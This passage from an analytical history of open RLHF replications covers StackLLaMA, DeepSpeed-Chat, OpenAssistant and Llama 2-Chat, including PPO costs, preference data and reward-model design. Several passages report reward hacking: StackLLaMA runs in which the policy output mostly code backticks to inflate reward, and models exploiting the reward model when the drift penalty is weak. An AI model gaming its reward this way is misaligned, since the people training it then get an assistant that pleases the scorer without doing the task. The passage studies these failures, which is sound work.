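Havrilla and colleagues built a related method into trlX. The networks share their lower layers, and training changes only the upper ones. On a simple sentiment task, the team could freeze about half of a model's layers without lowering the best reward it reached. Combined with LoRA and other memory-saving methods, this cut memory use for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by up to 75%.

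Next, the team needed preference data. Paying labelers was too expensive for a tutorial, so the team used Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. When one answer to a question scores higher than another, the pair can serve as preference data. The team sampled at most ten pairs per question, according to the *StackLLaMA* tutorial, because some questions have dozens of answers.

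StackLLaMA first fine-tuned LLaMA on Stack Exchange text for a few thousand steps, using the same next-token objective as pretraining and joining many texts end to end to avoid wasting computation on padding. It then trained the reward model for one pass over 100,000 pairs and tested it on another 50,000.

Votes are a rougher signal than a labeler's ranking, partly because an answer posted early has longer to collect them. Voters on these sites mostly judge technical answers, so a reward model trained on their votes learns little about how to write a tactful email or turn down a dangerous request. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) warn in the model's published description, *Llama-se-rl-peft*, that the model may do badly on questions outside the subjects in the data.

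In the PPO stage, the team trained only the adapter. This stage was unreliable, and the team described the published model as the result of "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps".

In some runs the reward suddenly jumped because the model was writing mostly the backticks that mark a block of code. Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank higher than those without, and the reward model had learned to score the backticks highly. The team saw this fairly rarely and expected the penalty for drifting from the starting model to counteract it.

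However, that penalty can go wrong by turning negative. It is an average of log(π/π<sub>SFT</sub>) over the model's answers, and the true average can't be negative as long as the program draws each token with the model's own probabilities. Many text-generation settings change those probabilities. TRL's FAQ, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, gives the example of top-k sampling, where the program considers only the *k* most likely tokens.

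In the extreme case, the model in training always picks the most likely token. If the starting model gives that token a probability of 0.6 at every step and the model in training gives it 0.5, each token contributes log(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, and a 100-token answer contributes −18. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.36 points for moving away from the starting model. PPO will optimize for that bonus without the code crashing.

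Because of LLaMA's license, Beeching and colleagues released only StackLLaMA's adapters, so users had to apply to Meta for the base model. They did not test StackLLaMA against ChatGPT and gave no test scores. They told readers that a trained model was "just the first step" for real use, and that the next was to evaluate it against other models. StackLLaMA meets the standard of a working pipeline, about four months after ChatGPT, but there is no evidence that it meets a higher one.

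### DeepSpeed-Chat and the time cost of PPO

StackLLaMA made PPO fit into memory, but PPO was also slow. Microsoft's DeepSpeed team worked on speed and released a program that takes a base model through all three stages with a single command. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, August 2023) describes how it works. With a 13-billion-parameter OPT model on eight 40 GB A100s, supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, the reward model 15 minutes, and PPO 10.8 hours.

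Generating answers can take up most of the PPO time, even though in Yao and colleagues' setup it is only about 20% of the computation and the training updates are the other 80%. Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from its memory for each one. A 13-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter takes up 26 GB. An 80 GB A100 can read about 2 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 13 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token of one answer would take less than 0.1 milliseconds at the GPU's top speed, so the processor is idle nearly all the time.

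Yao and colleagues used 256-token answers, each of which requires 256 of these passes. During training, the model can process the whole 512-token sequence of prompt and answer in one pass because all the tokens already exist. Generating many answers at once helps because each reading of the weights then serves all of them, but each answer in progress also takes up memory. Havrilla and colleagues found the same bottleneck. In their work, generation took up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass.

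DeepSpeed-Chat's Hybrid Engine stores the model differently for generation and for training. For training it uses ZeRO, which divides the weights and Adam's running averages among the GPUs. Before computing a layer, each GPU collects the weights it lacks from the others. This exchange is acceptable when one pass covers thousands of tokens, but during generation the GPUs would have to repeat it for every new token.

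The Hybrid Engine therefore switches to tensor parallelism for generation. Each GPU holds a fixed slice of every layer and computes its share, and the GPUs exchange only the much smaller intermediate results. A model that fits on one GPU doesn't need slicing. The engine also switches to faster generation routines and sets aside memory for the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't recompute them. It returns to the training layout once the answers are complete.

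Yao and colleagues report these times and costs for PPO on Microsoft's Azure cloud:

| Model | 8 A100s (80 GB) | 64 A100s (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 4.1 hours, $132 | – |
| OPT-13B | 9 hours, $290 | 1.25 hours, $320 |
| OPT-30B | 18 hours, $580 | 4 hours, $1,024 |
| OPT-66B | 2.1 days, $1,620 | 7.5 hours, $1,920 |
| OPT-175B | – | 20 hours, $5,120 |

These costs work out to about $4 per GPU-hour. They exclude the first two stages. With those included, training the 66-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs took about 9 hours and cost about $2,300. The figures also exclude the cost of human labels, which was a much larger obstacle for most groups.

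The runs were also short, each making one pass over 131,900 prompts. Even if all 64 GPUs had run at top speed for the full 20 hours, the 175-billion-parameter run would have used about 17 petaflop/s-days, compared with the 60 that OpenAI used on PPO for InstructGPT. The reward model in the worked examples had 350 million parameters, while OpenAI's had 6 billion.

Yao and colleagues claimed that DeepSpeed-Chat was over 15 times faster than existing systems. On machines with several GPUs, they measured it as 6 to 19 times faster than Colossal-AI and 1.4 to 10.5 times faster than a standard Hugging Face setup. Most of the gain came from generation, where it was up to 9 times faster than Hugging Face and 15 times faster than Colossal-AI. On one machine with eight 40 GB A100s, it could also train models with up to 50 billion parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for Colossal-AI.

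DeepSpeed-Chat's speed advantage nearly disappears against trlX, which Yao and colleagues left out of their comparison. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Havrilla and colleagues measured 2.1 samples per second per GPU for DeepSpeed-Chat and 2.0 for trlX. The figures were 0.44 and 0.41 with 6.7 billion parameters, and 0.14 and 0.12 with 30 billion, although at that largest size DeepSpeed-Chat was training only LoRA adapters and trlX was training all the weights. These measurements come from trlX's own developers, who had several more months to improve their code. Still, DeepSpeed-Chat probably came out "15 times faster" more because the other two systems were slow than because it was unusually fast.

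(The figures for larger models carry an extra uncertainty. Yao and colleagues state that 131,900 prompts of 256 tokens make 67.5 million tokens, but they make 33.8 million. Havrilla and colleagues calculated DeepSpeed-Chat's speed at 30 and 66 billion parameters from the number of prompts. If the token total is the correct number, the real speed was twice as high.)

Yao and colleagues tried to follow InstructGPT closely. They included options to mix pretraining text into PPO and to use a running average of the model's weights as the final version, both of which other projects often omitted. But they did not test their models against ChatGPT or report human ratings or benchmark scores. Their evidence of quality is a sample conversation in which the model writes that it is a big fan of Microsoft and then explains the company to a six-year-old. DeepSpeed-Chat reached the working-pipeline standard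 in under five months and made it cheap to try InstructGPT's method at model sizes that had been impractical for most groups.

### ChatGLM-6B, ColossalChat and StableVicuna

Other groups released chatbots along with, or instead of, training code. THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, released ChatGLM-6B, which has 6.2 billion parameters. *ChatGLM-6B* describes pretraining on about a trillion tokens of Chinese and English, followed by supervised fine-tuning, a step named "feedback bootstrap", and RLHF. Researchers could use the weights freely, and companies could too after filling in a questionnaire. THUDM wrote that the model gives answers in line with human preference, but that statement describes the purpose of RLHF and isn't a test result.

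ColossalChat was the Colossal-AI team's attempt to build a finished assistant from LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Synced's *ColossalChat* (2023) describes all three training stages, including human rankings for the reward model and InstructGPT's extra pretraining term. The team collected questions from social media and expanded them to 104,000 examples for about $900. Some of the instruction data came from OpenAI's models, so ColossalChat was partly an imitation model. The announcement claims results "comparable" to ChatGPT's but supports this only with a few sample outputs, such as an email and an answer to a quiz question. It also notes that limited data and computing power left room for improvement in some situations.

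CarperAI and Stability AI built StableVicuna by using trlX to further train Vicuna-13B, which had already been fine-tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations. According to *Stability AI releases StableVicuna*, they fine-tuned it on conversations from OpenAssistant and two collections of answers from OpenAI's models, one of which has 437,605 examples. They trained the reward model on OpenAssistant's rankings, Anthropic's comparisons and a Stanford dataset of human preferences. This was real RLHF with PPO, but it started from a model trained to imitate ChatGPT, so any success would be hard to credit to the human feedback.

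Stability AI introduced StableVicuna as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. ChatGLM-6B and ColossalChat had appeared weeks earlier, so the claim holds only if they don't count as large-scale. The "open-source" label is also doubtful, because users needed LLaMA's weights to reconstruct the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry also notes that nobody outside Meta knows what data LLaMA was pretrained on.

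### From running code to reproducing published results

PPO code can run without errors and still train a bad model in many ways. Havrilla and colleagues found that good results depended on a batch of at least 128 samples, a learning rate about ten times lower than in supervised fine-tuning, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation without subtracting the mean. If they trained for too long or made the drift penalty too weak, the model learned to exploit the reward model. Their paper gives the strength of that penalty as 0.005 in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix, so a replicator can't tell which to use. The trlX release notes list a correction to PPO's central probability ratio in version 0.4 and another to the logarithm of that ratio in version 0.7, which was released after trlX added LLaMA support.

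Havrilla and colleagues trained assistants of 160 million to 20 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a reward model that was 72% accurate. Human raters preferred the PPO model to the supervised fine-tuned model of the same size at least 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the PPO stage worked, but it doesn't show how the models compared with ChatGPT, because raters compared each one only with its own earlier version. The project also relied on an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write additional prompts for PPO.

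Benchmark results from Havrilla and colleagues show that a complete training pipeline can make a model worse. Their 20-billion-parameter base model answered 25.9% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a trivia test. It scored 4.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.7% after PPO. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PPO directly, it scored 22.7%. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop and that it needs high-quality data. Part of the drop may come from format, because a chatty answer can contain the right fact and still fail an automatic check.

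Larger training runs remained difficult for longer. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a former contributor to TRL wrote in 2024 that some prominent colleagues considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. *NeMo-Aligner*, an attempt to deal with this, praises TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat as starting points but aims at runs on more than 1,000 GPUs, whereas *DeepSpeed-Chat* had reported results on up to 64.

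Reproducing OpenAI's older and simpler research on summarizing Reddit posts also took well over a year. Havrilla and colleagues trained models on that task in 2023, and raters preferred their PPO summaries to those of the supervised models over 70% of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters. But Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* in March 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT, and described their work as the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results improved with model size. They listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered. Their models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released from the original research.

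## OpenAssistant and preference data from volunteers

By the spring of 2023, outsiders could run every stage of InstructGPT's recipe, but they still had little human preference data to train on. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, collected some and released its dataset on 15 April 2023, four and a half months after ChatGPT. Other teams went on to train with the dataset. OpenAssistant also released an assistant alongside it, which its developers reported people liked nearly as much as gpt-3.5-turbo, but that comparison did not hold up.

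The project belonged to LAION, a German association for open AI whose image datasets had helped make Stable Diffusion possible. In *OpenAssistant*, an article for the technology site heise online, Hahn names the developer Andreas Köpf and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher as the project's driving forces. Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository to 13 December 2022, 13 days after ChatGPT's release. The oldest message in the final dataset is from 16 January 2023, according to OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*.

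OpenAssistant planned to follow InstructGPT, according to its repository's front page. Volunteers would write more than 50,000 prompts with answers for supervised fine-tuning. They would then rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, and repeat the ranking after each round of reinforcement learning.

Volunteers mostly ranked answers that other volunteers had written. According to LAION's documentation for the project, different people could answer the same prompt, so the demonstrations already came in sets to compare. This was presumably convenient, because ranking could begin before the project had a working model, but it may also have weakened the later reinforcement learning.

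### Conversation trees and the five tasks

OpenAssistant stored its data as conversation trees. Each tree starts with a prompt, which branches into answers from volunteers playing the assistant. Each answer leads to a follow-up from someone playing the user (the "prompter"), and so on. Any path down from the opening prompt reads as an ordinary conversation.

According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), the site at the time collected at most two answers to each message and one follow-up to each answer, and aimed for nine messages per conversation tree. A prompt with two answers, a follow-up to each, and two answers to each follow-up makes nine messages, which form four different conversations and three pairs of competing answers. One more answer from a volunteer therefore adds both a demonstration and something to rank, without anyone having to write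 a new conversation for it.

The website split the work into five kinds of single-step task, so that a volunteer who left after five minutes had still produced something usable.

| Task | What the volunteer did |
|---|---|
| Create a prompt | Wrote the opening message of a new tree |
| Reply as assistant | Wrote an answer, often after some research |
| Reply as prompter | Asked for clarification, followed up or changed direction |
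| Label a message | Checked it for spam and broken rules, and rated its quality on a five-point scale |
| Rank assistant replies | Put two or more answers to the same message in order |

Volunteers wrote far more prompts than the project could use, so it used a lottery to choose which ones to expand into conversation trees. Answering as the assistant took the most effort and earned extra points, though many volunteers said it was the most enjoyable task.

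Anyone could sign up, so the site needed several checks. Three people reviewed each new prompt before anyone could reply to it, and three reviewed each reply. The software deleted a reply that received more than four red flags, and halted a conversation tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages. Volunteers earned points toward public leaderboards, but they received many of the points for an answer only after others had ranked it highly and confirmed that it wasn't spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most reports, down-votes and negative labels.

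The written guidelines told volunteers to rank answers by accuracy and helpfulness, not length, and to rank an answer that admitted ignorance above a wrong one. They were more permissive than OpenAI on risky requests. Volunteers playing the assistant were supposed to refuse illegal or highly inappropriate requests, but otherwise to explain the dangers without avoiding the question. This permissiveness later affected comparisons between the resulting model and ChatGPT.

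Volunteers could also paste in ChatGPT's answers to collect points, and enough of this would have unintentionally turned OpenAssistant into a project that imitated ChatGPT. The team searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", banned people it caught, and deleted their contributions. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't have caught everything.

Some evidence suggests that moderation worked. Deleted messages averaged 4.6% on an automatic toxicity test, compared with 1.0% for retained messages. Both scores are low, which suggests that most deletions were for other reasons, such as factual errors or bad grammar.

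### Merging conflicting rankings

OpenAssistant had three people rank each set of answers, whereas OpenAI had usually relied on one. It merged their rankings with Tideman's method, a voting procedure also called ranked pairs. For every pair of answers, the program counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the majority preferences one at a time, starting with the strongest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

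Suppose two volunteers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, so the program accepts those preferences first. It then accepts the 2–1 preference for A over B, which makes the merged ranking A, B, C.

The program has to skip a verdict when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose three of seven volunteers rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3, and no ranking can satisfy all three majorities. The program accepts both 5–2 verdicts, which together put A above C, so it drops the 4–3 verdict. The merged ranking is again A, B, C.

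OpenAssistant probably had little use for this feature. With two answers there can't be a circle, and the method is just a majority vote. With three answers and three voters, a circle always consists of three 2–1 verdicts, so there is no weakest one to drop. The merged ranking also doesn't record how strongly people agreed, which matters more for training. The reward model's loss function treats a 3–0 preference the same as a 2–1 preference.

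### What the volunteers produced

The April dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages from over 13,500 volunteers, along with 461,292 quality ratings. In *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, Kilcher (2023) advertised "over 600k human-generated data points", which seems to be roughly the sum of the messages and ratings. The number of usable conversations is much smaller. Of 66,497 conversation trees, only 10,968 were complete, while 52,159 consisted of a single unanswered prompt still in the lottery.

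The project did best at collecting demonstrations. Its dataset contains 69,614 assistant messages, more than five times the number of answers OpenAI used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. However, many of these messages are in languages other than English, and some are the answers volunteers ranked last.

Rankings were scarcer. If every complete tree had the nine-message shape described above, the dataset would contain about 33,000 pairs of ranked answers. This estimate is rough because the settings changed during collection, but it is well below InstructGPT's 200,000 or more pairs and below the roughly 50,000 that Hugging Face thought a reward model usually required. Only about half the messages in the final dataset's complete trees are in English, so a reward model for English would have had even fewer pairs.

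The data also comes from a fairly narrow group. A small number of heavy users contributed a large share of it. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The project announced the survey on its Discord chat server, so the most committed volunteers were probably the most likely to respond. Spanish is the second most common language because well-known people in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicized the project. OpenAI's contractors were a narrow group too, but OpenAI paid them and could decide how they divided their time, while Kilcher and colleagues depended on enough volunteers choosing to rank answers.

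### The claim of near-parity with gpt-3.5-turbo

The April version of the paper also reported a preference study, in which people compared answers from gpt-3.5-turbo with those from the project's fine-tuned version of Pythia-12B, a permissively licensed base model with 12 billion parameters. The team had trained larger models from LLaMA, but licensing problems had delayed their release, according to Hahn. The study collected 7,042 comparisons from 348 submissions. Ties made up 16.4% of the comparisons, and the project's model won 48.3% of the rest, with a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points.

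If ties are split equally, the open 12-billion-parameter model scores 48.6% against gpt-3.5-turbo, a gap of about 10 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale. Taken at face value, this result means the model had almost caught up in four and a half months. It had done so without reinforcement learning, because the team was still working on its RLHF models.

In November 2023, public votes on Chatbot Arena gave the project's Pythia model a rating of 890, compared with 1109 for gpt-3.5-turbo. With that 219-point gap, the Pythia model would be expected to beat gpt-3.5-turbo about 22% of the time. It scored 4.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.94 for gpt-3.5-turbo. On MMLU, it answered 27% of the questions correctly, hardly better than guessing among four options, while gpt-3.5-turbo answered 70% correctly. Using developers' own announcements to date replications would therefore put parity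 at 4.5 months, even though this model was still far behind gpt-3.5-turbo.

Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues dropped the claim from the October version of *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), whose benchmark results showed large gaps between a Pythia model and gpt-3.5-turbo. The paper then appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The study was far off despite its 7,042 comparisons, partly because it used only 22 prompts, four of which gpt-3.5-turbo refused to answer, according to the appendix. OpenAssistant's model had learned from volunteers who were told not to dodge questions, and its biggest wins came where gpt-3.5-turbo refused or hedged. When asked how to build a bomb, OpenAssistant's model advised against it but then listed steps. When asked whether Joe Biden or the podcaster Joe Rogan would win a street fight, it picked Biden for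 his experience and height, while gpt-3.5-turbo declined to speculate about violence.

The appendix gives the votes for each prompt, so readers can recalculate the result. The Pythia model's win rate falls to about 40% without the four refusals, and to 34% without two more prompts on which gpt-3.5-turbo hedged. heise online gave the same 40% figure when it covered the release, and reported that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had also criticized the claim on Twitter.

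Refusing a silly question about a street fight is a real fault in an assistant, and users can reasonably hold it against gpt-3.5-turbo. But refusals made up 18% of the test, probably a much higher share than in ordinary use, and preferring an answer to a refusal shows little about how capable the answering model is.

Refusals also can't explain the whole difference. A 34% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 115 points, around half the gap the Arena later measured.

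The small number of prompts also makes the result less certain than the 1.28-point margin of error suggests. That margin treats the 5,889 votes that weren't ties as independent, but each submission covered about 20 comparisons on average, so most people judged nearly the same set of 22 prompts. Adding voters makes the estimate more precise only for those prompts. If the win rate varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumed value, for illustration), the margin of error for prompts in general would be about 10 points. This makes a wrong result much less surprising, though it doesn't explain why the error favored OpenAssistant.

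The remaining explanations are conjecture. The team recruited participants through Discord and social media, so many of them were probably supporters of the project, and some may have recognized the model's style. Participants also judged prompts they hadn't written. Arena visitors ask about things they want to know and may be quicker to notice a bad answer. The published examples contain errors that would annoy someone who needed the answer:

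- One prompt asks why a short program in Haskell, a programming language, fails. gpt-3.5-turbo correctly explains that the function calls itself forever on even numbers, while OpenAssistant's model blames the indentation.
- Another asks for a program that collects data from the user and draws a bar chart. OpenAssistant's model wrote one that never asks the user for anything.
- On the origin of the word "barn", OpenAssistant's model made up a root meaning "wooden structure". gpt-3.5-turbo gave the correct one, an Old English compound meaning "barley house".

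The Arena may also have tested a slightly different version of the model. The version in the preference study was trained partly on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. This might have made its answers more appealing. It was therefore not trained purely on human data, even though the project had promoted human data as one of its main advantages. Only a second study that changed the prompts, the participants and the model one at a time could show how much each contributed.

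### Reinforcement learning on rankings of human answers

The project eventually completed all three stages. It trained its reward models as OpenAI had and ran PPO with trlX. The October version of the paper compares two assistants built on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, one trained only with supervised fine-tuning and the other with RLHF as well. The RLHF model scored 1068 on an Elo-style rating, and the supervised model scored 979. If that rating works like the Arena's, the RLHF model would win about 63% of the time. RLHF brought no gain on two other measures.

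Kilcher and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the rankings, which compared answers written by people rather than by the model being trained. The reward model therefore learned from human-written text but was then used to score text generated by the model.

A volunteer's bad answer might be a careless one-liner, and the better answer next to it might be longer and well organized. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns to tell careless answers from careful ones. But a fine-tuned assistant hardly ever writes careless one-liners, and its bad answers tend to be fluent and tidy, with a made-up fact in the middle. If few volunteers wrote answers with that fault, the training data has few examples of people rejecting it, and the reward model may give the made-up fact a high score. PPO then makes the problem worse, because it trains the assistant to produce whatever the reward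 model overrates.

The dataset does include some text written by models. Kilcher and colleagues count 8,576 synthetic messages, and the sample record in the final dataset's description is a reply from one of the project's early models. Even if all the synthetic messages were assistant replies, they would make up only about an eighth of the assistant replies in the dataset.

OpenAI and Anthropic had avoided the mismatch by having people compare answers from the models they were training, and Meta would do the same for Llama 2-Chat. Later public data came closer to this. Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, says that its preference dataset, unlike OpenAssistant's, contains the outputs of 20 language models. For most open projects, these answers would still have come from models other than the one being trained, but they would at least have had a model's typical faults.

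The mismatch is a plausible explanation, and it fits Bai and colleagues' finding that fresh comparisons helped. But the paper's comparison doesn't test it. That would require training a second reward model on rankings of the 30-billion-parameter model's own answers and keeping everything else the same. Several other causes would fit the results equally well. The project had few ranked pairs, spread over many languages. The reward models it had announced in April had around 1.4 billion parameters, while OpenAI's had 6 billion. PPO is also sensitive to its settings, as the trlX team had found.

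The RLHF stage may also have worked better than it seems. If the two measures that stayed flat mainly tested knowledge or skill, which RLHF does little to add, even a successful RLHF stage would probably have raised only the rating.

### The end of the project

The original plan was to repeat the ranking step with each improved model, but that would have needed a steady supply of volunteers, which OpenAssistant didn't have. It collected 161,443 messages in about three months up to the April release and only 47,141 more in the nearly seven months that followed, a drop from about 54,000 messages a month to about 7,000. The final dataset has 13,854 complete trees, 2,886 more than in April.

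The project found a new source of feedback in this period through a public chat site it had opened. The repository's front page asked people to give the assistant's replies a thumbs up or down. These were judgments of a model's own answers, which the rankings mostly lacked. However, the free chat service needed people to maintain it and computing power, which Stability AI and Hugging Face donated.

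Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in a video on 24 October 2023, almost 11 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Willison's summary, *OpenAssistant is Completed* (2023), the team considered the project a success because others were training on its data, but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and handling moderation.

Some supporters were angry about how this happened. In a complaint on the project's GitHub page titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita accused the leaders of promising a revolution and then going silent. A team member replied that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers were willing to take over the management.

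## Llama 2-Chat and the full recipe at company scale

Unlike OpenAssistant, Meta could pay labelers for months and retrain a large model as their judgments came in. On 18 July 2023, 7.6 months after ChatGPT's release, Meta published the weights of Llama 2-Chat, a family of assistants trained with every stage of OpenAI's recipe and some additions. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes the procedure in far more detail than OpenAI gave for ChatGPT, and reports that human raters liked the largest model about as much as gpt-3.5-turbo.

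The paper dates the training to between January and July 2023, so Meta started within about two months of ChatGPT's release and took at most six and a half months. Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, said in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023) that the team had "rushed so fast" from the original LLaMA to Llama 2 and had prioritized ordinary language over code.

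Meta probably saved some time by testing techniques on its old model. Touvron and colleagues first tried one technique, added after the third version of the assistant, on the original LLaMA. This suggests they were already refining the RLHF stages before the new base model was ready.

### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, but the team found that many of the millions of available examples lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It set them aside and paid vendors for several thousand new examples. The results improved notably, though the paper gives no figures for this. Data from different vendors also produced models of markedly different quality, so the team had to check the data it bought.

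Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. That was about twice the number of prompts in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning and less than half the number of assistant messages that OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote. Meta trained for two passes over its demonstrations, as OpenAI had for the models it then trained with reinforcement learning.

The team stopped collecting written answers after examining 180 examples by hand and comparing the labelers' answers with the fine-tuned model's. The model's answers were often just as good, so paying people to write more looked like poor value. Meta moved the effort to having people compare answers.

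Touvron and colleagues give two further reasons for preferring comparisons to demonstrations. A model trained on demonstrations imitates its careless writers along with the good ones, and it has trouble becoming better than the best of them. People can also judge answers they couldn't have written. They write that many on the team first preferred demonstrations and regarded reinforcement learning as somewhat shadowy. Nathan Lambert, who set up the RLHF team at Hugging Face, said in Latent Space's *RLHF 201* that the paper reads as if skeptics had written it and been surprised.

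Checking 180 examples was a sensible way to decide how to spend the next month's budget, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. The team didn't train a second model on, say, 100,000 demonstrations to see whether more data would have helped.

### Comparisons of the latest models' answers

For each comparison, a labeler wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta used pairs instead of OpenAI's longer rankings so that labelers could cover more prompts in the same time.

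The two answers came from different variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and varying it makes the answers less alike.

The vendors delivered 14 weekly batches, with 1,418,091 comparisons in total:

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 547 | 159 |
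| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 653 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 662 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 724 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 1,008 | 259 |

Meta took six weeks to collect 196,000 comparisons, roughly the low end of the range for InstructGPT's total. The last batch alone was larger than the first six combined. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to new labelers and to practice. They asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and deliberately collected more long conversations over time. If the batches arrived in consecutive weeks, the first came no later than mid-April, around the time OpenAssistant released its dataset.

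The weekly schedule mattered because a reward model loses accuracy when the chat model changes. OpenAssistant's reward models were trained on human-written answers but then had to score a model's answers, and Meta's would have faced a milder mismatch after each round of training. For example, once a chat model nearly always answers both parts of a two-part question, a reward model trained to favor complete answers does little to separate its good answers from its bad ones.

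Training also favors answers that the reward model overrates. For example, if each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of ten answers will beat the average by about 2.2 points. On average, half of that lead is error. A chat model trained on such answers learns whatever the reward model overrates, along with some real improvement. New comparisons can correct this because labelers see the overrated answers next to better ones.

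Meta's tests give only weak evidence of how large this effect is. OpenAssistant's reward model agreed with the labelers on 67.7% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data but on only 53.8% of Meta's pairs, barely above chance. Meta's pairs were probably just harder, since the accuracy of Meta's own helpfulness model also fell, from 72.0% to 63.2%. OpenAssistant's model fell about five points more. Unfamiliarity with Meta's answers could explain at most those five points, and a weaker model might have lost them anyway.

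The pairs also became harder to judge over the 14 weeks. As the chat model improved, labelers more often rated the preferred response "negligibly better" and less often "significantly better". Late comparisons were therefore less useful than early ones for training the reward model to recognize obvious faults, but only they could train it on the current model's responses.

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert agrees that comparisons should come from the model in training or a closely related model, but adds that the need for this is not well documented. His description of how such data is bought shows why small groups struggled to copy Meta. A typical contract lasts six weeks, while Meta collected comparisons for 14. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer often has to throw out much of the early data while the instructions are being worked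 out. If the buyer's training code isn't ready, the comparisons become outdated before they can be used.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the best answer by one standard can be the worst by the other. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. A single model would have to learn to reward detail and also recognize when it is dangerous. Labelers also followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety comparisons, and for safety they tried to write prompts that would provoke a bad answer.

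Each reward model did best on its own kind of data. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model was 63.2% accurate and the safety model 56.2%. On safety pairs, the safety model was 64.5% accurate and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The safety model was therefore poor at judging helpfulness. Justifying two models would also require comparing them with one model trained for both jobs, and these figures don't include that comparison.

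Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a score. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the chat model. With less knowledge, it couldn't distinguish a true statement from a plausible invention, and might reward the invention. OpenAI and the DeepSpeed team had both used reward models much smaller than their largest assistants.

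Meta also changed the loss function to use the labelers' four levels of preference. It subtracted a margin *m* from the difference in scores:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

The team tried two sets of margins. The small set was 1 for "significantly better", then 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and the labeler called it significantly better, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. The small margin reduces the one-point difference to zero, which raises the loss to 0.69, and the large margin raises it to 2.13. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart when labelers saw a bigger difference between the answers.

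Adding a margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness pairs only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. Accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.4% and 80.7%, respectively. Margins also pushed scores toward the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues consider a possible problem for PPO. A group copying the recipe could probably leave the margin out.

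During PPO, the training program had to turn the two scores into one. Writing *s* for the safety score and *h* for the helpfulness score, it used

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag or } s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the threshold of 0.15, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The team had also tagged prompts likely to provoke unsafe answers, and these tags covered some of the answers the threshold missed. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness affected the score only if the safety model had learned to reward it. Meta mixed 10% helpfulness data into that model's training and found that this helped it choose between two safe answers.

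### Five versions of the chat model

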